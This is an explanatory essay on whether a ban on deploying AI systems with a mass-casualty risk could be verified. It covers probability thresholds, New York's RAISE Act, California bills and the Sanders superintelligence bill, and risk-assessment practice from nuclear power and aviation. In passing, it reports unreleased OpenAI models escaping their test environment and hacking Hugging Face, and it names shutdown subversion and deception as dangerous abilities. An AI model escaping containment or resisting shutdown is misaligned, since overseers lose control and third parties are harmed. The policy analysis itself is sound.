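# Can a ban on deploying AI systems that might kill many people be verified?

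## What the ban would forbid and what it means to verify it

A deployment ban forbids the use or release of any artificial intelligence (AI) system whose chance of causing mass death is above a stated threshold. In its simplest version, nobody may deploy an AI system that has a non-trivial chance of killing many people. Verifying the ban means gathering and judging evidence on whether AI developers are complying. As with most bans, this requires finding out what somebody did. It also requires judging how likely a system is to cause a disaster that has not happened, and no instrument measures that probability.

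Support for such rules has grown quickly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign initiated by the French Center for AI Safety and signed by more than 200 prominent people, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a prohibition on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. Much of the worry comes from inside the field. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' attempt to build superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, is "comparable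 to playing Russian roulette". When the head of a company that sells AI gives such odds, it is natural to want a law against selling systems that carry that risk. President Trump, however, has resisted measures that might hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition.

Amodei's figure does not establish whether any particular system would break the ban. It concerns the future of AI as a whole, has no end date, and could include bad outcomes that don't kill many people. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) quotes a more specific estimate from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year. But the estimate covers every system that anyone might build in those ten years, while a regulator has to decide about a single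 system.

### Filling in the blanks

Each part of the one-sentence ban needs a definition before anyone can check compliance. A developer can use a model internally long before customers see it, so "deploying" could cover more than the public launch most people will think of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, counts a system as deployed once a company makes it available for "direct, economically relevant use" by people inside or outside the company. One reason to include internal use is that developers might keep certain dangerous systems to themselves, and tests of public products would reveal nothing about those systems. A rule limited to sale and public release would be easier to police but would not apply to them.

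Even the wider definition does not clearly cover a system that is still being tested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (2026), unreleased models from the company OpenAI broke out of their testing environment in the second half of 2026 and hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. A ban on deployment would not obviously have applied to that incident.

The ban has to define both "non-trivial chance" and "many people" as numbers. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the first, because people ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a late parcel but would ground an airline over a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. For the second, Anthropic's draft bill, as Tom's Hardware describes it, starts at more than 50 people killed or injured, while some campaigners have only human extinction in mind. Lowering the death toll while keeping the probability fixed makes the ban stricter, because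 every event that kills a million people also kills more than 50.

The period is the part of a risk estimate that people most often leave out. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year and the years are independent, it adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade and about 1 in 100 over a century. A developer who quotes the yearly figure and a critic who quotes the figure for the century can therefore seem to disagree when they have the same estimate of the risk.

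Suppose a law forbids anyone to deploy an AI system that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This law and the estimates that follow are invented for illustration. A developer wants to deploy a new model and estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the limit. An outside reviewer examines the same model and estimates 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, so the two estimates give opposite answers about whether the deployment is legal.

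### Is the risk above the line, and is the system in use?

This law is breached only when a model's risk is above 1 in 10,000 and somebody has deployed it. A developer may keep a far riskier model on a disconnected computer, or deploy a safe one to everybody, without breaking the law. An accused developer can therefore answer either that the model is safe enough or that nobody has deployed it, and a verifier needs a way to test each answer.

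Deciding whether a system is in use takes different evidence from deciding whether its risk is above the line. Any use would already have happened, and may have left server records, customers, electricity bills or employees who know about it. A determined developer can conceal all this, and proving that no hidden deployment exists is harder than finding one that does, but there is still a fact to discover. Judging the risk means estimating the chance of something that may never happen.

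Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, points out in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that nuclear rules work with measurable amounts, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that count as a "significant quantity". If a law banned owning that much, the inspector's main difficulty would be finding the metal. After finding it, the inspector could weigh it, and if the owner disputed the reading, they could weigh it again on a better scale with a third person watching. In the invented AI case, the developer has hidden nothing and the model is available to examine, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of 100.

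A plutonium law also involves a judgement about danger, because somebody had to decide that 8 kilograms was an amount worth worrying about. But they made that judgement once, before any inspection, and inspectors don't have to repeat it. If a ban states its limit as a probability, somebody has to make a new judgement for every model.

Hernandez thinks this rules out one type of proposal. Some campaigners would define the AGI they want to ban (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argues that such a rule cannot take effect until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. As stated, the argument does not apply to the ban discussed here, because a probability threshold can be applied in advance, using an estimate like the one the reviewer has in the invented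 case. But if nobody can support such an estimate well enough to convince a regulator or a court, the rule would go unenforced until a disaster provided the proof.

Hernandez would rather prohibit measurable precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might permit dangerous development and deployment only after international approval of a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They find this hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, so they too mostly work with measurable substitutes, in their case limits on the amount of computation used to train a model. Such substitutes are far easier to check, but as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying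 International Agreements on AI*, somebody must then show separately that a system which passes the technical rule is one the public need not worry about.

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, much like the division between risk and use. The verifier has to establish that the AI activities a developer declares are described truthfully and have the required properties, and that there are no large undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues add that someone who wants to break the rule will choose whichever check is easiest to get past, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Even a flawless method of estimating risk would be of little use against a developer with a secret data centre, and watching every data centre perfectly would not reveal whether the developer or the reviewer is right about the model.

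### Verification, evaluation, audit and enforcement

These four words overlap in everyday use, and writers on AI do not always distinguish them. Verification is the broadest. Brundage and colleagues use it for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, while Baker and colleagues use it for checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. The two senses are compatible, because a developer who says it is complying is claiming that the model's risk is below the ban's threshold, or that nobody has deployed it. Scher and Thiergart speak only of giving one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. That seems the right aim, because verification comes in degrees, and a rule has to state or imply how much confidence is enough.

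An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might check whether a model gives a beginner usable help with a biological weapon. (Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of companies.) The result is a score or a description of behaviour, and somebody has to supply the reasoning that leads from that result to a probability that 1,000 people will die.

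In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the developer's evidence, methods and claims. Auditors may run their own evaluations, but they also read internal records, interview staff and check whether the developer's tests support its conclusions. In the invented case, the developer ran evaluations and used the results to reach an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The reviewer, acting as auditor, examined the developer's reasoning and reached an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

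Enforcement is what happens to a party that has broken the rule, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model. Baker and colleagues keep it separate from verification and note that nuclear practice does the same. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The two can still overlap, since chips designed to block unapproved models would verify and enforce at once. A developer's refusal to let inspectors in can also count as a violation, whatever the inspectors would have found.

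### What "1 in 10,000" means for something that happens once

Suppose the developer deploys the model and the year passes without a disaster. That is little evidence for either estimate over the other, because the developer put the chance of a year without a disaster at 99.999% and the reviewer put it at 99.9%. What the two disagree about depends on what these probabilities mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out several answers, two of which matter most here.

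On one reading, a probability is a frequency, the share of similar cases in which the event occurs. This reading suits the encyclopedia's example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Out of 10,000 radium atoms, about four will decay in a year, and anyone with the right equipment can count them. For the AI model, the equivalent would be 10,000 systems like it, each running for a year, with a mass-casualty event in one of them. Nobody has 10,000 such systems, and it is unclear what "like it" should mean. The comparison group could be every AI model ever released, or only those with similar abilities, and each choice would give a different frequency. Parts of the estimate may still be based on measured frequencies, such as how often a safeguard fails when testers attack it, but the final number is not.

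The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is. Philosophers have traditionally explained this through betting. Your degree of belief in an event is the price you would consider fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. For a ticket that pays $1 million if the model causes a mass-casualty event this year, the developer's estimate implies a fair price of $10 and the reviewer's implies $1,000. The legal line corresponds to $100. Nobody needs to place the bet or be able to collect on it, because the prices only express how confident the developer and the reviewer are.

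Under the frequency reading, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. Under the degree-of-belief reading, both can be free of error in a limited sense. A person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability (the chances of an event and of its absence must add up to 1, for instance), and on the standard account the person must revise them by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. Two people can do both and still differ a hundredfold because they started from different assumptions. Estimates can also be tested for calibration, by comparing them with how often the events in question occur. This works for weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and soon learn the results, but it cannot work directly for someone estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters at odds of 1 in 100,000.

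An official who mostly believes the developer may still have to conclude that the model is over the line. Suppose the official is 90% confident in the developer's figure and gives the remaining 10% to the reviewer's. The official's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.000109, which is slightly above 1 in 10,000. Confidence of 90% would be respectable in many kinds of inspection, but with a line this low, a modest doubt about the estimate can affect the result more than the estimate itself.

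A ban that says only "a chance above 1 in 10,000" therefore leaves open which probability it means. It can hardly mean the developer's sincere belief, since a sufficiently optimistic company would then comply whatever the evidence showed. It might mean the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, regardless of what anyone thinks. The encyclopedia treats this as a separate concept of probability, and it is probably closest to what legislators would intend. But some philosophers doubt that such a number always exists, and the concept's defenders offer no procedure for finding it. Or the law might name an expert body and adopt its estimate, much as most people adopt the forecaster's figure for rain. That would give the verifier a definite number, but the developer could still dispute whether the body deserved that deference.

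## From "might kill many people" to a line that can be checked

The American legislators who came closest to enacting such a ban described the forbidden risk in words, without giving a probability. Their wording determines what an inspector would have to check.

### New York's ban on "unreasonable risk"

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed both houses of the state legislature in June 2025. It barred large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from deploying one if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

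The Act defined most of these terms closely. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Deployment included the developer's own use of a model, but not training or evaluating it. The ban would therefore have covered a model that a company kept for its own staff, but probably not one that escaped during a test, as OpenAI's models did before they hacked Hugging Face.

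An inspector could have checked much of this from records. The main test for a frontier model was whether its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and companies have logs and bills that show both. But the Act didn't specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as "unreasonable", over what period, or how to estimate it. It did require developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it let the attorney general read their safety plans almost unredacted. The attorney general would have had plenty of evidence about a model, but would still have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. A developer that lost could have faced an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation.

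The RAISE Act's ban applied whether or not the developer had judged its model to be an unreasonable risk, so an inspector had to assess the model itself. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself determined to be an unreasonable risk, but the Act's text has no such condition. If it did, an inspector would search the company's files for an assessment that found unreasonable risk, and a company that never wrote one would escape the ban.

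Opponents criticized the vagueness. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), a letter on behalf of the technology trade association NetChoice, called the Act's standards "perilously ambiguous" because developers cannot foresee every misuse of a technology with almost unlimited uses. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the attorney general would get "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as unreasonable.

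In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill back with its entire text crossed out. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports, citing people who had reviewed the document, that the replacement was a near copy of California's SB 53 and contained no ban on releasing dangerous models. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in their next session. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors negotiated on that basis and won back some of what they had lost, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended version, which takes effect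 on 1 January 2027, does not include the ban or otherwise restrict deployment on grounds of risk.

Hochul's main stated reason was vagueness. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) gave another reason for copying California, that it reduced "patchwork policy" across states. Neither statement mentions the deployment ban. Legislators could have fixed a lack of specificity by specifying the risk, but the amendment deleted the ban without replacing it. Political pressure may explain more than the stated reasons do. David Dayen, a journalist critical of the rewrite, reports that Tech:NYC and a venture capitalist who opposed the bill had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that supporters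 of the bill held one too.

The amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, mostly requires documents. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law now defines this risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deployment now means only making a model available to third parties, although the framework must also address risks from internal use. An inspector can easily check whether a company has published its framework and whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours.

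Part of the ban survives indirectly, because the attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises in its framework not to deploy models above a certain threshold would break the law by deploying one. But the company chooses the threshold, and can change it as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Since the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

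### A veto, a pledge and a ban on superintelligence

California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using or releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks but does not ban any deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of the deployment ban from New York's law perhaps the most significant of the changes that brought it into line with California's.

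Companies had by then made a similar promise voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a threshold and kept to it, but a company with a lax threshold can keep the promise and still deploy a model that others consider too risky.

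*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, proposes that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. A system would qualify if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, if it could easily be modified to reach that level, or if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that the bill's full text was not yet public.

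Under this definition an inspector would only have to find out what a system can do, not estimate the chance of a disaster. That should be easier, but the summary does not specify which humans the system must match, or on how many tasks. A model that outperforms the average adult on most written exams might already qualify, while one that outperforms every expert in all but a few fields might not, if the remaining fields are judged to matter. Testing for the ability to overthrow humanity is harder still, because nobody can run the full test. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be banned, and testers can at least check for that ability in a laboratory.

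### Should the law name the disaster or its precursors?

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez wants a ban to name measurable precursors like these abilities instead of the disaster itself. Besides the plutonium limit, her nuclear examples include limits on test explosions and on the range and payload of missiles. For AI, she offers autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as possible equivalents, though only as illustrations. She would also hold companies strictly liable, so a prosecutor would need to prove only that a company had crossed the line, not that it meant harm or was careless.

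Hernandez considers the objection that courts apply vague standards every day. Juries decide whether a driver was reckless, for example, though no statute specifies what probability of a crash makes driving reckless. She answers that society can absorb the mistakes courts make in ordinary cases but might not survive a mistake about an extinction-level system. She also expects AI bans to rely on fines, as the European Union's AI Act does, and fines give companies a reason to satisfy the letter of a vague rule while defeating its purpose. She compares this to the way multinationals legally avoid most of their tax bill.

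A vague rule, such as the ban on reckless driving, can be enforced before a disaster. Police can stop a driver who is doing 100 miles an hour past a school, and a court can convict them even if they hit nobody. The RAISE Act would have worked the same way. It forbade creating an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask for an injunction before any harm occurred, so Hernandez's objection that an outcome-based ban comes too late does not apply to it.

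Jurors know roughly how dangerous it is to speed past a school, because thousands of people have crashed while speeding. But they have no comparable experience of AI systems causing mass deaths, so they would have to rely on experts, who might disagree as widely as the developer and the reviewer do in the invented case. Recklessness also depends partly on state of mind. In most American courts it means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor can prove it with emails showing that managers read a warning and went ahead. That is much easier to verify than the probability of a disaster, but a recklessness standard would not catch a developer who sincerely but wrongly believed its model was safe.

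Judging whether a risk is "unreasonable" also requires a probability. The usual idea, as the American judge Learned Hand put it in 1947, is that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a court applied this to the invented case and valued each life at $10 million, so that a disaster killing 1,000 people would be a harm of $10 billion. The expected harm would be $100,000 a year on the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000, and $10 million a year on the reviewer's estimate of 1 in 1,000. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would be compulsory on the reviewer's estimate but not on the developer's, so the court would still have to choose between the two.

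Hand's comparison could also permit deployments that a numerical limit would forbid. Withholding a leading model for a year might cost a developer far more than $10 million, so a judge who followed the arithmetic strictly might find deployment reasonable even if the reviewer's estimate was right. That estimate is ten times the limit in the invented law. A real judge might well refuse to trade lives against revenue in this way, but a law that used the word "unreasonable" would not require the judge to refuse.

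A precise rule can also fail, by covering the wrong things. In the discussion below the article, Hernandez says that the American ban on assault weapons was usable as law because it listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. A later commenter argues that much of the ban depended on whether a rifle looked military, and that it left more powerful hunting rifles legal. If the commenter is right, inspectors could enforce the list perfectly and still do little about the gun deaths the ban was meant to reduce. Choosing the wrong precursors for an AI ban could have the same result, and Hernandez's own reasoning suggests that this mistake would be as intolerable as one made by a court.

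### Risk, capability and compute

A regulator therefore wants a line that is easy to check and closely tracks the danger. Koessler and colleagues compare three candidates. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm, like the one in the invented law. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

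Compute is the easiest to check. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, and an inspector can confirm it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But compute measures risk only indirectly. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and greater capability makes certain disasters more likely, but neither relationship is exact. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

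Some campaigners would make a compute threshold the ban itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper threshold is a hundredth of New York's 10^26. It would have prohibited the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. The public used GPT-4 for years without any mass-casualty event. Another commenter on Hernandez's article defends starting with a deliberately overbroad definition, arguing that nobody knows where the danger begins and that governments can narrow the rule as they learn more. That is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it would forbid many harmless systems.

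A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. In a technique called distillation, developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which may fall well below the threshold. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computing used to make them cost more than $5 million, but the amendment dropped this provision. A small model trained mainly on biological data could also be more useful to a terrorist than a huge general-purpose one. And because training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a threshold that is initially cautious gradually becomes permissive.

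Capability thresholds relate more directly to the danger, because they concern what a model could do in the wrong hands. They are also easier to check than risk, since testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. A model that can help design a pathogen might be quite safe if only a dozen screened scientists can use it, but a capability rule that ignored access would still ban it. The same rule could allow a model just below the threshold, even if millions of people used it and some combined it with other tools. It would also allow a model whose dangerous ability nobody had thought to test.

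Of the three, only a risk threshold directly limits what the public cares about. It can take account of safeguards, attackers and the number of users, and it applies equally to a pathogen and a cyberattack. Its weakness is that it relies on an estimate, which may be wrong. If the developer in the invented case has been too optimistic, the law will allow a model it was meant to stop, and if the reviewer has been too pessimistic, the law will needlessly deprive people of a useful model. The errors are also unlikely to be random. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that regulators may need to make their own to verify compliance.

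Koessler and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Applied to the invented law, this would mean starting from the limit of 1 in 10,000, working out how much help with biological weapons would push the risk above it, and testing each model for that level of help. The developer and the reviewer would probably still disagree by a large factor, but their disagreement would be about where to put the capability threshold. A regulator could settle that once for many models, though it would have to revisit the threshold as attackers and defences changed. Until risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A strict ban with a number in it would go further than they recommend.

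### What a number leaves undecided

Legislators who chose a number anyway could look at other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treat 1 in a million as acceptable and 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The invented law's limit equals the level Britain considers unacceptable, and the developer's own estimate of 1 in 100,000 falls between the two British levels. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to call strict, though an AI model might bring larger benefits than a tunnel, which could justify a looser limit.

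The period over which risk is measured also needs more thought than it usually gets. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months for AI because it suits the business cycle, but they note that a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A law that counted only deaths within a year of deployment would miss that attack. If the law instead limited each model's risk over its whole life, the inspector would need to know how long the developer planned to keep the model in service, because a model with a constant yearly risk adds to its total risk every year it is in use. Either way, the law must define what counts as a new model, or a developer could release a slightly altered version every month and claim a fresh allowance for each.

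Another choice is whether to limit total risk or added risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people this year is 1 in 1,000 without the new model and 1.05 in 1,000 with it. The total is more than ten times the legal limit, but the model adds only 1 in 20,000, half the limit. A limit on total risk would ban every model, even one that had no effect on the danger. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer added risk for dangers that already exist.

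Added risk depends on what the model is compared with. If rival models already give terrorists the same help, one more may add almost no risk, and each developer can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own. Koessler and colleagues worry particularly about estimates that take account of models competitors are expected to release, because every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that its competitors will. Comparing the model with a world without AI would avoid this problem, but it would require estimating how dangerous that world would be, and nobody can observe such a world any longer.

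The last choice is whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them combined. Suppose a regulator approves 20 systems, each with just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster per year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 − 0.9999^20, or 1 in 500 per year, and about 1 in 50 over ten years. The public would face about 20 times the risk that the law seemed to allow, even though every developer had obeyed it.

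The assumption that the systems fail independently is probably wrong. If all 20 relied on the same safeguard, one new method of attack might defeat them all in the same week. The chance of at least one disaster would then be lower than 1 in 500, and if the systems always failed together it would be only 1 in 10,000. But a failure of all 20 at once could kill many more people than a failure of one. If each system's estimate is right, the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed 1 in 500, the sum of the separate chances. The estimates may leave something out, though, because a reviewer who tests each model alone may miss what a criminal could do with two of them, such as using one to plan an attack and the other to write the software for it.

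A legislature could instead set one limit for all systems together. The American authorities that license rocket launches made a similar change. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same in total. If 20 AI systems shared a limit of 1 in 10,000 equally, each would be allowed 1 in 200,000. The developer in the invented case would then exceed its limit, because it estimates its own risk at 1 in 100,000. A 21st system would reduce every system's share, so a legal model could become illegal because another company had released a new one. To check one developer's compliance, an inspector would need a list of every system in use, a risk estimate for each, and some idea of how they might fail together.

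## How a probability of disaster is calculated

The hypothetical law sets its limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, so someone has to estimate that chance. For events too rare to count, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each from whatever evidence exists, and combine these into a chance for the whole accident. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such estimates for decades, and several groups have recently tried to produce them for AI.

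### Multiplying along a path and adding the paths

An analyst begins by listing the events that could start an accident. For example, a nuclear plant could lose power from the grid, which it needs to run the pumps that cool the fuel. The analyst then asks what else would have to go wrong before the fuel melted. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, and its backup generators fail to start on 1 such occasion in 1,000. In 1 of 10 of those cases, the staff cannot restore power before the batteries run out. With these invented figures, the chance of a meltdown by this path is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Each figure after the first is conditional, meaning that it applies only when the earlier steps have happened.

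An event tree is a diagram that runs forward from the starting event, while a fault tree runs backward from the disaster to its possible causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, adapts both to AI and gives two rules for combining the numbers. If every step has to happen, the analyst multiplies their chances. If any one of several independent paths is enough, the total chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of the separate paths. For small chances, this is almost the same as adding them. If there were also a 2 in 100,000 chance per year that a burst pipe melts the fuel, the total chance of a melt would be about 3 in 100,000 per year.

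Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a result when the steps share a cause that the analyst has missed. If two generators each fail 1 time in 100, both will fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are unrelated, but close to 1 time in 100 if the usual cause is a flood that disables both. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once.

The answer also has to reflect the analyst's uncertainty about each step. The analyst gives a range for each step instead of a single figure, and a computer draws a value from every range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of answers. The spread reflects only the doubts that the analyst put into the ranges, so it does not account for a cause of failure that nobody thought of, such as a flood.

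### How nuclear regulators use the numbers

American law requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection", a phrase about as vague as the RAISE Act's "unreasonable risk". Regulators at first relied on cautious engineering assumptions and did not quantify the remaining risk, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They had no method for doing so until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

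In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but not its confidence in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the stated margins of error were "greatly understated". It also criticized the treatment of shared causes. When the study's analysts didn't know how closely two failures were linked, they had often calculated one probability for unrelated failures and another for completely linked ones, then taken the geometric mean. For the two generators above, those probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the method would give 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the first and a tenth of the second, without any evidence of how closely the generators' failures are linked.

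The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. It was more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for estimating the total danger.

The accident led the NRC to define how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 it set a goal that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or roughly 1 in 2 million per year. This goal is hard to check against a plant's design, so the NRC also uses reference values for events inside the plant. Each year, the chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material below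 1 in 1 million.

Even "large release" proved hard to define. According to the NRC history, the agency's staff gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition combined with the 1 in 1 million figure would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. They proposed using the core damage value instead, along with a 1 in 10 limit on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these give a limit of 1 in 100,000, which later NRC guidance adopted as its reference value for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

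The invented law's limit of 1 in 10,000 equals the NRC's core damage value, but the NRC's value has far less legal force. In 1990 the Commission found the uncertainties still so great that "quantitative PRA objectives should not be used as licensing standards or requirements" (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment). It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate, and judges individual plants by whether they follow the regulations. A law that banned any AI model with an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000 would make the estimate a binding limit, which nuclear regulators were unwilling to do after 15 years of practice.

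### One in a billion, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation comes closer to putting a number into law. American rules require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this in its guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues convert that to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

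Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different failures capable of destroying it, and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. The billion-hour standard therefore applies to each type of failure, and the risk for the whole aircraft is about 100 times higher.

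No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. Engineers instead use the measured failure rate of each part to show that a disaster would require several unlikely failures at once. They apply the strictest standard only to failures they classify as catastrophic, and that classification depends partly on what they expect the pilots to do.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A major failure is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so the software was allowed to rely on a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and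 March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software repeatedly. The pilots, who faced several other warnings at the same time, could not regain control, and 346 people died.

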